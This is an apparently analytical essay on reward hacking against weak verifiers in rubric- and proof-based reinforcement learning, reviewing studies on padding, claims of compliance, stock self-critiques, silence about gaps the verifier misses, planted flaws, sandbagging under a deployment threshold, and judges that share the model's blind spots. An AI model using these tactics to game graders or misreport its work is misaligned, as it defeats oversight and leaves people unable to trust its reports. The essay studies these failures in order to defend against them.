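A fixed rubric still needs a model to apply it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that model, the verifier, is weak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training verifier had begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by importance, three stronger models all rejected.

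| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel would not have given most of the credit the model was learning to earn. The model's performance also declined on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

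The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. A proof verifier could make the second mistake by filling in a missing step and crediting the proof for it.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this kind of mistake. They took 1,000 medical responses that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything needed to satisfy it, leaving only generic statements. One training judge still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and the other in 69.8 percent. Their remedy is to have the judge score separately whether a requirement is satisfied, whether the response contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and then use the lowest of the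 three scores.

Even accurate grading could not make up for an incomplete rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material could raise an answer's score.

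Proof grading works differently, because DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier checks for defects. An extra claim earns no points by itself and gives the verifier another place to find an error, but leaving out a step can also lower the score. The generator should therefore drift toward long proofs if the verifier detects gaps more reliably than false statements, and toward short ones if the reverse is true. We can't tell from the medical results which would happen.

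### Easy for a model, easy for a reader

Designers partly want a preference for checkable proofs, because readers need to follow an argument and a correct proof that nobody can verify is of limited use. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether making solutions easier for a small model to check also makes them easier for people to check.

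In one experiment, rewarding a model only for right answers to grade-school word problems with known answers raised its accuracy but made its solutions harder to follow. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded the prover in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. As the rounds progressed, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, until those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. The sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to identify as wrong, although that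 result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions and got more problems right than the original model, but fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the correctness-only model.

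The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge, and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover similar to its verifier can simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they do not rule out poorly chosen training settings. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator starts from a copy of its verifier, so proofs that are easy for this verifier to grade may not be easy for people to grade. For example, a model might easily check a long coordinate calculation that a mathematician would find tedious to read.

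Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of grade-school problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A prover trained in the ordinary way reached only 22.3 percent, though Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing the solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

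The same division could let a proof generator search with any method and make the result readable later. But Kim and Lee test whether the translator is faithful by comparing final answers, and every proof of a given theorem has the same conclusion. A translator could replace a difficult argument with an easier but flawed one and still pass. A designer would need to check that the translated proof uses the original argument.

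The main objection to rewarding checkability is that it can remove methods that some problems require. Suppose a problem can be solved only by an argument that is hard to grade, and that the argument succeeds 5 percent of the time it is tried. If the generator tries it in 16 of 64 attempts, it has a 56 percent chance of finding at least one proof. If training has reduced those 16 attempts to one, the chance is 5 percent. Average success on ordinary problems might hardly change, so the loss could go unnoticed until the generator is given such a problem.

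### Keeping harder arguments in use

Mahmoud and colleagues' results strongly support using better verifiers. The case for using several verifiers, or running the same one several times, is less straightforward. Suppose a single check accepts 98 percent of correct proofs that use an easy method, 80 percent of correct proofs that use a harder method, and 30 percent of flawed proofs. Three independent checks would give the following acceptance rates.

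| Proof | One check | All three must accept | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy to grade | 98% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Correct, harder to grade | 80% | 51% | 90% |
| Flawed | 30% | 3% | 22% |

Requiring unanimity removes most flawed proofs but greatly increases the advantage of the easy method. A majority vote reduces that advantage but lets more flawed proofs through. Neither rule helps when all the checks miss the same kind of flaw, which is likely when they come from the same model. DeepSeekMath-V2 already has the meta-verifier confirm each reported defect when it labels proofs. Doing the same when computing the generator's reward could protect correct but unfamiliar arguments from mistaken objections, but it would require more computation.

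Fixed problems and criteria prevent the generator from making its own test easier, but fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between outputs. *RARE* (2026) tracked the initial criteria in a system that writes video scripts and found that more and more of them eventually gave full credit to all eight scripts in a group, so GRPO could not use those criteria to compare the scripts. Human designers can replace such criteria, but *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that automatically generated criteria tend to emphasise general qualities such as clarity and coherence over the knowledge a task requires.

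GRPO compares only proofs of the same problem, so proofs of an easy problem gain no advantage over proofs of a hard one. It does not protect methods whose proofs are hard to grade, because those proofs still compete with easily graded ones in the same group. Li and colleagues stored a proof when it was the only one in its group to succeed and reused it in later training. This might help, because it gave a rare success more than one chance to influence the model. However, if they had stored several successful proofs of a problem, they reused the one about which the model was least uncertain, which could favour familiar methods.

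A designer can also look for the bias before training begins. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions about access to computer systems, a task in which a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter. One verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the outcome. The verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Word counts stayed unremarkable, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding.

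Arunkumar and colleagues had measured beforehand how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure that would follow, but did not reliably predict its severity. For proofs, a designer could collect correct proofs of the same theorems by different methods, then copy each one and plant an error or remove a step. The verifier's scores would show which correct methods it undervalues and which flaws it misses.

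Further checks are needed during training because the generator's proofs change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no amount of a verifier's own records is enough to determine which accepted answers are wrong, so some independent judgments of correctness are necessary. Their analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so their audits examine only accepted ones. An audit to detect whether the generator is using a narrower range of proof methods would also have to include rejected proofs, because correct but hard-to-grade arguments would end up there.

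Experts could regularly grade samples of both kinds on a fixed set of problems and record each proof's method. A method might become rarer because it often fails, in which case the generator would be learning something useful. But if experts still found the method correct as often as the alternatives, the grading would be the likely cause. As with planted flaws, comparing the generator with one trained on the proof reward alone would show how much of the change came from the self-assessment reward.

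## Writing the self-critique the verifier expects

A generator can learn what the verifier tends to write about a certain kind of proof and write the same thing without checking whether it is true. If the verifier often writes that an induction proof treats its base case too briefly, the generator can write this about every induction proof. This strategy is harder to recognise than the others because an honest self-critique also resembles the verifier's analysis. The difference shows only when the proof changes, because an honest critique changes with it.

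Shao and colleagues do not report seeing this in their training. Their experiment with 32 threads per problem cannot rule it out, because the final verifier graded those proofs.

### What the generator knows about its grader

The generator's prompt contains the verifier's scoring rules almost word for word. Shao and colleagues included them so that the model could maximise its reward by deliberate reasoning instead of trial and error. The prompt also instructs the generator to explain in its self-critique why a correct step seemed doubtful at first and why it holds after all. But the generator can write a doubt and a reassurance about any step without checking it. The meta-verifier ignores positive statements about the proof, so a false reassurance lowers the reward only if the self-score is also wrong.

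The generator also starts from the verifier's weights. The verifier had already been trained both to list defects and to judge whether a list of defects is acceptable, so the generator starts with some training in applying the meta-verifier's rules, although its prompt does not mention them. From the second iteration on, each new verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's skills in checking and writing proofs. An error about what counts as a valid step can therefore pass from the verifier to the generator and back.

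The third opening is silence, since the meta-verifier's defect check passes any self-critique that names no defects.

### When a stock critique or silence pays

Suppose the verifier gives 0.5 to 60 percent of a generator's proofs, 1 to 20 percent and 0 to the remaining 20 percent. The generator ends every response with the line "some details are omitted" and a self-score of 0.5. Its score matches the verifier's on 60 percent of the proofs and is half a point off on the rest, so the average agreement is

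$$0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.8.$$

The generator isn't hedging between two extremes here, because 0.5 is simply the verifier's most common verdict.

The meta-verifier then checks the line. It should reject the line on correct proofs, but the line is probably true of half-right proofs and also of wrong ones, since a proof with a fatal error usually omits something. If the meta-verifier accepts it in both cases, the stock critique receives 0.7 of the self-assessment reward. A generator that examines every proof and gets every score right, but whose specific diagnoses of flawed proofs receive an average rating of $m$, gets $0.2 + 0.8m$, which is higher only if $m$ exceeds 0.625. The stock critique has an advantage because a vague complaint is hard to refute. A meta-verifier could require each defect to point to a particular step, but then the generator could name the step that the verifier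 criticises most often.

A generator that suspects a gap but can't locate it can instead report no defects. On a half-right proof, a self-critique that names no defects and gives a score of 1 gets full marks from the meta-verifier and half marks for agreement, for a reward of $0.24 \cdot 0.5 = 0.12$. An honest self-score of 0.5 with a diagnosis gets $0.24m$, where $m$ is the meta-verifier's score, so reporting no defects gets more reward when $m$ is below 0.5. If the generator names the real gap 40 percent of the time and an imaginary one otherwise, the honest critique gets 0.096 on average.

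Silence can pay even when the diagnosis is perfect, if the generator has learned which gaps the verifier overlooks. Let $u$ be the chance that the verifier misses a minor gap that the generator has found. When the verifier misses it, the proof scores 1 and a self-score of 0.5 is half a point off. If the meta-verifier still recognises the gap once it is pointed out, the two options earn on average

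- $0.24(1-u) + 0.12u$ for reporting the gap,
- $0.12(1-u) + 0.24u$ for keeping quiet.

Not reporting the gap earns more reward when $u$ is above one half. If the meta-verifier also misses a gap that the verifier missed, which is plausible because they are the same model, reporting that gap earns nothing and the threshold drops to one third. A generator trained this way would learn to report the errors the verifier usually finds and leave out those it usually misses, which readers need more.

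The meta-verifier's rule also favours short lists of defects. Suppose a proof has two possible defects, which are real with independent probabilities $a$ and $b$, and either would justify the generator's self-score. If the self-critique names only the first, its expected rating is $a$. If it names both, the rating is 1 when both are real, 0.5 when one is and 0 when neither is, so the expected rating is $(a+b)/2$. Adding the less likely defect therefore lowers the expected rating. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

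### Models that exploited what a checker ignored

The access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues involve the opposite omission. The verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so the model padded its explanations. A second verifier, which rewarded citing the true reasons but did not penalise false ones, also led to padding. The measured reward reached 0.974 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average, so the flawed verifiers caused the decline, not the training method.

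DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier penalises critiques for reporting false defects but not for missing real ones, so the same pressure should produce critiques that report too few defects. Comparing the self-score with the verifier's score limits this, because a critique that omits every defect usually comes with a self-score of 1, which loses reward if the verifier finds the flaw. The comparison does not discourage leaving out a second or third defect that wouldn't change the score.

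Arunkumar and colleagues could not reproduce the size of the damage. In the original runs, the model trained on the sufficiency check ended 0.22 below the models trained on the exact reward. In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.10. The padding recurred in all ten. The model also padded its explanations on real access policies it had not seen, and these explanations got a higher overall score than those of any other model tested because they left out so little.

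Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that some models wrote what the judge was checking for. They trained models to answer open-ended science questions. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, and a 32-billion-parameter judge decided which criteria an answer met. Before reinforcement learning, one model imitated answers from a larger teacher model, which had seen the criteria and was told to maximise the score without mentioning them.

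During reinforcement learning, this model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the criteria. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The model wrote that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria. The excerpt that Wang and colleagues print contains no derivation, yet the judge gave the answer full marks. By step 600, a search for key words and phrases flagged 75.2 percent of answers as containing such claims.

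Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new decisions, and checking whether the quotations contained the required content lowered the score by only 0.018. In 41.2 percent of groups, the original grading had given all eight answers full credit, so GRPO could no longer use the judge's score to tell good answers from bad.

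A second model went through the same reinforcement learning after a different preparation, in which it wrote its own answers and the teacher, which could see the criteria, supplied the probabilities for each next word. Only 1.7 percent of this model's answers were flagged, and regrading barely changed its score (from 0.894 to 0.889). Both models had the same flawed judge, so what a model has learned before reinforcement learning seems to affect whether it finds the flaw. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model may have picked up claims of compliance from the teacher's answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator starts with more knowledge of the grading, since it has already worked as the grader and is given the rules in every prompt.

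The parallel with proofs is limited because DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier scores the proof without the self-critique, so a claim of rigour in the self-critique cannot raise the proof reward, though one inside the proof might. In another of Wang and colleagues' runs, the teacher had no instruction to maximise the score, and the model learned to write outlines in which it told the reader to "discuss" or "provide" something instead of doing so itself. By step 896, 42.6 percent of the answers were outlines of this kind, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The mathematical equivalent would be a proof that introduces a calculation and states its result without carrying it out.

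### Judges that share the model's mistakes

*Soft-SVeRL* describes training in which a 7-billion-parameter model followed written instructions and judged its own answers against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. As the model drifted toward answering "yes" to every question, its score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps.

The paper gives two reasons. The first is that every update changed the judge as well as the writer, so the model could raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this within each iteration because it finishes training the verifier before it starts training the generator. The second reason does apply to DeepSeekMath-V2. A judge that shares the writer's habits is likely to be overconfident about exactly the answers that the writer most readily produces.

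A second run separates the two causes. When a separate copy of the original model served as the judge, the trained model scored 73.8 percent after 200 steps, practically the same as at the start, so the copy's judgments neither harmed nor improved it. With a different model of 20 billion parameters as the judge, it reached 82.4 percent. The larger judge was also better, so independence alone does not explain the difference. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier should do better than the copy did, because it was trained on mathematicians' scores, while *Soft-SVeRL*'s copy had no training as a judge.

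The clearest measurements of shared mistakes are in grade-school mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou kept accuracy low by asking for short answers with little reasoning, and separately checked the final answers against the correct ones.

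After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94 percent of its own answers, up from 72 percent. Its accuracy was 21 percent before training and 20 percent after. The wrong answers had become more convincing to other judges as well as to the model that wrote them. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 65% | 91% |
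| A larger model from the same family (14 billion parameters) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| The original model, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

The answers that fooled the judges were tidy and rather short but contained arithmetic mistakes, so padding or odd formatting did not explain why the judges accepted them. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The acceptance rate was still far above the accuracy, but the gap did not widen.

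The effect depends on how often the model is wrong. The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and when the model could reason at length and got about 84 percent right, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. In proof training, the danger would therefore be greatest on hard problems, where most attempts fail. The effect is not inevitable even there, since the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs with a Gemma model. Zhou's judges also had no special training, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is trained to identify specific defects, which a meta-verifier then checks.

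### Which countermeasures catch a shared error

Suppose the verifier and the generator's self-critique each miss 20 percent of the errors in the generator's proofs. If the misses are independent, 4 percent of the errors escape both. If both miss the same errors, 20 percent escape, and the self-critique finds nothing the verifier missed. Countermeasures differ mainly in whether they help when both miss the same errors.

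Meta-verification does not catch an error that both models miss, because neither names a defect for the meta-verifier to check. The rise in critique quality to 0.96 is not evidence that it does, because the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that misses every error.

A stricter meta-verifier can also check for omissions. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs, mostly at university level, and had experts mark the errors. Their meta-verifier compares a model's critique with the expert's, so a missed error lowers the critique's rating. Experts agreed with its ratings 96.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 percent for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons, and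 a comparison of scores alone would have rewarded them in full. Across all models, requiring the reasons to match lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points.

This method catches shared errors because the standard comes from experts. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier this way with about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, but DeepSeekMath-V2's training produces far more proofs than experts could annotate. An option that needs less expert work is to ask the meta-verifier to look for missed errors. *ScalePRM* (2025) contains a prompt that has a model go through another model's verification step by step and report whether it missed any errors. But the meta-verifier then has to search the proof for errors, a harder task that Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid giving it, and a model with the verifier's weights would probably miss the same ones.

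The meta-verifier could also compare the self-critique with the verifier's own list of defects for the same proof. A silent critique of a half-right proof would then be rated zero whenever the verifier had found the gap, so silence would no longer earn 0.12. But this would reward the generator even more for predicting the verifier's list, and it still wouldn't catch errors that both models miss.

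Regrading that ignores claims of correctness counters the behaviour that Wang and colleagues found. A proof verifier could likewise be required to quote the passage that establishes each key step, which would expose a calculation that is announced but never done. Quoting would not expose a false inference that both models accept. Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only to evaluate their models, so it is unknown whether a model trained with it would learn to get around it.

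A judge from another model family catches some shared errors. In Zhou's experiment, Llama rejected 43 percent of the wrong answers after training, while the original model rejected 9 percent. But rewarding the model when judges from all three families approved did not solve the problem. By the end of training, all three judges accepted 73 percent of the model's wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The model had learned to write errors that fool judges in general, as a fourth judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85 percent, up from 56 percent.

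*Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports that with proofs too, a judge from another family often misses the same errors as a model's own judge, and more reasoning effort recovers only some of them. A model is also not always worse at judging its own work than another model's. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 checked proofs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with an accuracy of 0.92 and its own with an accuracy of 0.81, but Gemini's accuracy was 0.91 on its own proofs and 0.89 on o3's. Because the two models wrote different proofs, o3's lower accuracy on its own may be partly due to those proofs being harder to check.

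Changing how the judge worked helped most in Zhou's experiment. When a prompt told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted 1 percent. In another run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

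Two correct proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common but the theorem, so a verifier cannot compare its proof with the generator's in this way. It could instead try to prove individual steps before reading the generator's arguments for them. Kong and colleagues found that strong models often overlook errors as verifiers that they seldom make when writing proofs, which gives some reason to try this. The benefit would depend on the verifier's ability. When Zhou applied the method to programs, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier would also tend to fail on the same steps as the generator, because the generator began as a copy of it.

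Retraining the verifier on new proofs removes errors that it misses only some of the time. If each of the 64 independent analyses used for automatic labelling has a 5 percent chance of finding an error, at least one finds it 96 percent of the time, and if the meta-verifier confirms the error, the proof is not labelled correct. If the chance is 0.1 percent, all 64 miss the error 94 percent of the time. DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure then labels the proof 1, and the next verifier is trained to score it as correct. Retraining can therefore entrench a shared error, at least in the last two iterations, where no human annotated the proofs. Spot checks could easily miss a rare kind of error.

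*Soft-SVeRL* combined automatic labels with examples whose labels were known. The known examples, repeated votes and a penalty for approving items in failed answers brought the IFEval score to 75.6 percent after 100 steps. Adding the model's newest answers, labelled by its own votes, raised the score to 76.3 percent, and using more votes per item raised it to 77.0 percent. However, only the examples with known labels could correct a mistake on which all the votes agreed.

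A designer can easily create proofs with known errors by planting an error in a correct proof. If the verifier and the generator's self-critique both miss the planted error, they share a blind spot, and the designer knows this without relying on either model's judgment. The test also exposes stock critiques, which stay the same whether the generator is assessing the correct proof or the broken one. An even simpler check is to attach self-critiques to different flawed proofs of the same problems. If the meta-verifier accepts them nearly as often as with their original proofs, the critiques were not specific to those proofs.

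Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant or that a model wrote when asked to. Training may produce other kinds, and the reward encourages the generator to omit from its self-critique any that the verifier misses. To find these errors, experts have to read proofs that the verifier and the generator both scored 1.

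## Paying for honesty separately, or not at all

Most of the countermeasures so far address one strategy at a time, but two published designs affect all of them at once by changing the link between the proof reward and the self-assessment reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training in which a model earns a reward for reporting honestly on its own answer, but that reward doesn't influence the answer. NVIDIA used DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, without the self-assessment part, for the system it entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

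### A second output with its own reward

A confession is a second output that the model writes after its answer when a system message asks for one. It lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. OpenAI uses this score to train only the confession, so an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

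OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke hallucinations, broken instructions, cheating and scheming. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, including those that complied. The model would therefore have left about 9 percent of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its responses, and 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. Almost all the failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed.

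In another experiment, a weak model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the grader caught fewer and fewer violations. Yet the share of violations that the model confessed rose to nearly 100 percent. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had met the requirement, so the model was not simply confessing every time. OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the rise the reward caused.

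### What separation would change for proofs

Separating the rewards in DeepSeekMath-V2 would mean training proof-writing only on the verifier's score and self-critique only on the self-assessment reward. OpenAI reports no results on proofs, so the effects in the table are predictions from the formula, assuming that training the self-critique does not change how the generator writes proofs.

| Strategy | Self-critique rewarded separately | Self-critique not rewarded |
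|---|---|---|
| Confessing flaws in every proof | still pays on hard problems | earns nothing |
| Giving a middle score | still pays when the verdict is uncertain | earns nothing |
| Planting a flaw | no longer pays | no longer pays |
| Choosing proofs with a predictable grade | no longer pays | no longer pays |
| Choosing proofs the verifier accepts more readily | still pays | still pays |
| Writing the critique the verifier expects | still pays | earns nothing |

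Planting a flaw can increase the reward in the original design because the proof is also rewarded for the description of its flaw. If only the proof reward trains the proof, an honest attempt with a 10 percent chance of success earns 0.076 on average, while a planted flaw earns nothing. Likewise, the method that the verifier accepts more often then earns more, even if another method is much easier to judge.

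Separating the self-assessment reward from the proof reward does not remove false confessions, because they never depended on the proof reward. The threshold $p < m/(1+m)$ comes from comparing two ways of earning the self-assessment reward, and separation changes neither. Hedging, stock critiques and silence about gaps that the verifier tends to miss persist for the same reason.

Separating the two rewards makes some of the remedies easier to use. For example, a penalty for false confessions, however large, no longer affects the ranking of proofs. A very heavy penalty would still encourage over-claiming, so a stated probability with a proper scoring rule is the better choice. If the calibration reward trains only the stated probability, even the doubled squared error that ruined accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments gives the generator no reason to fail. The closest test in mathematics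 is Ma and colleagues' method, which keeps the two rewards apart in this way.

If a GRPO group contains one self-critique for each of eight different proofs, a critique can score above the group average merely because its proof was correct and there were no defects to find. A designer could avoid this by comparing several self-critiques of the same proof. But then every stated probability in the group concerns the same verdict, and Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes predictions too extreme in that situation. The designer would therefore have to leave out the division.

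Separate rewards also do not guarantee separate behaviour, because the same weights produce both outputs. Training a generator to report flaws might change how it writes proofs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this concern about confessions and puts its own honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the adapter cannot change that answer. For a proof generator, however, some spillover may be welcome, since practice in finding flaws could help it avoid them.

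### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

A judge of confessions can make mistakes, as a judge of answers can. Barak and colleagues argue that models will usually confess honestly anyway, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so it does best by cheating. If a lie in the confession also has a 50 percent chance of success, an honest confession is the better choice as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to exactly what it did, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

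The word-count experiment fits this argument well. Once the confession identified a sentence that was too long, even a poor counter could confirm it. But the truth was also easy for the model to report. A proof generator whose honest attempt has failed may not know where the gap is, or that there is one. If it doesn't, it has to do more mathematics to report truthfully, but no work to claim success. The argument applies best to deliberate faults, such as a planted flaw, and worst to the sincere mistakes that a self-critique is mainly supposed to find.

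A small independent reproduction of the word-count task supports this distinction. Models without confession training often misreported their own compliance, but most of these errors disappeared when the prompt made them number every word before reporting. The errors had come from a failure to check rather than from dishonesty. Any of the models could count words when told to, but no comparable instruction lets a generator find a subtle gap in an olympiad proof. More time for checking would probably still help.

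The argument also depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes, not only on how often it makes them. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10 percent of true admissions. If it does so at random, an honest model earns 90 percent of the reward and cannot improve on that by lying. But if the judge always rejects admissions of one kind of error, and that kind accounts for 10 percent of failures, a model can earn the full reward by learning to deny those errors and admit the rest. Training on more examples averages out random mistakes but gives the model more chances to learn the systematic ones.

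A model that can only roughly predict its judge may still do best by being honest, since it loses the reward if a lie is caught. Designers therefore have a reason to vary the judge or let it think longer than the model it judges. This incentive to be honest is weak in DeepSeekMath-V2, because the generator starts as a copy of the verifier and can probably predict it well.

Confession training also changed less than one might infer from the 4.4 percent. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer training run. Even before training, the model's confessions were mostly accurate when it had not misbehaved. The trained model more often named the objective it had failed after misbehaving, whereas the untrained model had often said it was unsure. This is an improvement, but the reports may have become more thorough as much as more honest. The comparison also looked only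 for the bad behaviour each test was meant to provoke, so it would not have counted a confession to some other, invented fault as an error.

Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, the one most like planting flaws. The model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it more often admitted that its answers were wrong without saying that it had wanted to stay below the limit. A proof generator does the same if it plants a flaw and then describes it accurately without saying that it planted the flaw deliberately. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier would give that critique full marks. A confession could include a question about effort, but a judge could seldom tell from the proof alone whether the reply was true. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a model might answer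 questions honestly and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### NVIDIA's training without the self-assessment reward

Moshkov and colleagues largely follow DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design, but they set the weight of the proof reward to 1 and that of the self-assessment reward to 0. They do not explain why. One plausible reason is that using only the proof reward saves the compute needed to run a meta-verifier on every self-critique.

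The model still had to write the self-critique. *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, NVIDIA's page accompanying the released model, says the training prompts ask for a rigorous solution and a self-evaluation. The standard prompt in the competition system repeats DeepSeek's warning against cheating and adds that the model will be penalised, although the training reward contained no penalty for a false self-score. The prompt for choosing the final submissions tells judges to ignore any self-evaluation.

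The competition system relied on separate verification instead. Three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote proofs: the general release, one fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning with the proof reward. In the first round they made 384 attempts at each problem. The two specialised versions then each judged every proof eight times, for a total of 6,144 judgments per problem. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. Otherwise it revised the best candidates and tried again.

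The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than the threshold for a gold medal. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Removing the self-assessment reward evidently did not prevent strong results, though the system also used three models and a lot of computation. A comparison on 30 development problems, in which each version wrote, verified and revised proofs by itself, is a better measure of the reinforcement learning. The version trained with the proof reward scored 180 out of 210 points, and the general release scored 162. Moshkov and colleagues did not train a version with the self-assessment reward for comparison.

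They also tested how well each version judged 300 proofs from the development problems. They treated a proof as correct if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it the full 7 points. Each version judged every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgments gave full marks.

| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
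| General release | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained with the proof reward | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions, all 16 judgments | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The reinforcement learning was meant to improve the writing of proofs. It also made the model a much stricter judge of them, but not clearly a better one. The general release was 2.4 times as likely to accept a correct proof as an incorrect one. After training, the ratio was 2.9, so an acceptance became only slightly more informative. A rejection became much less informative, because the model had rejected incorrect proofs three times as often as correct ones before training, and only 1.4 times as often afterwards.

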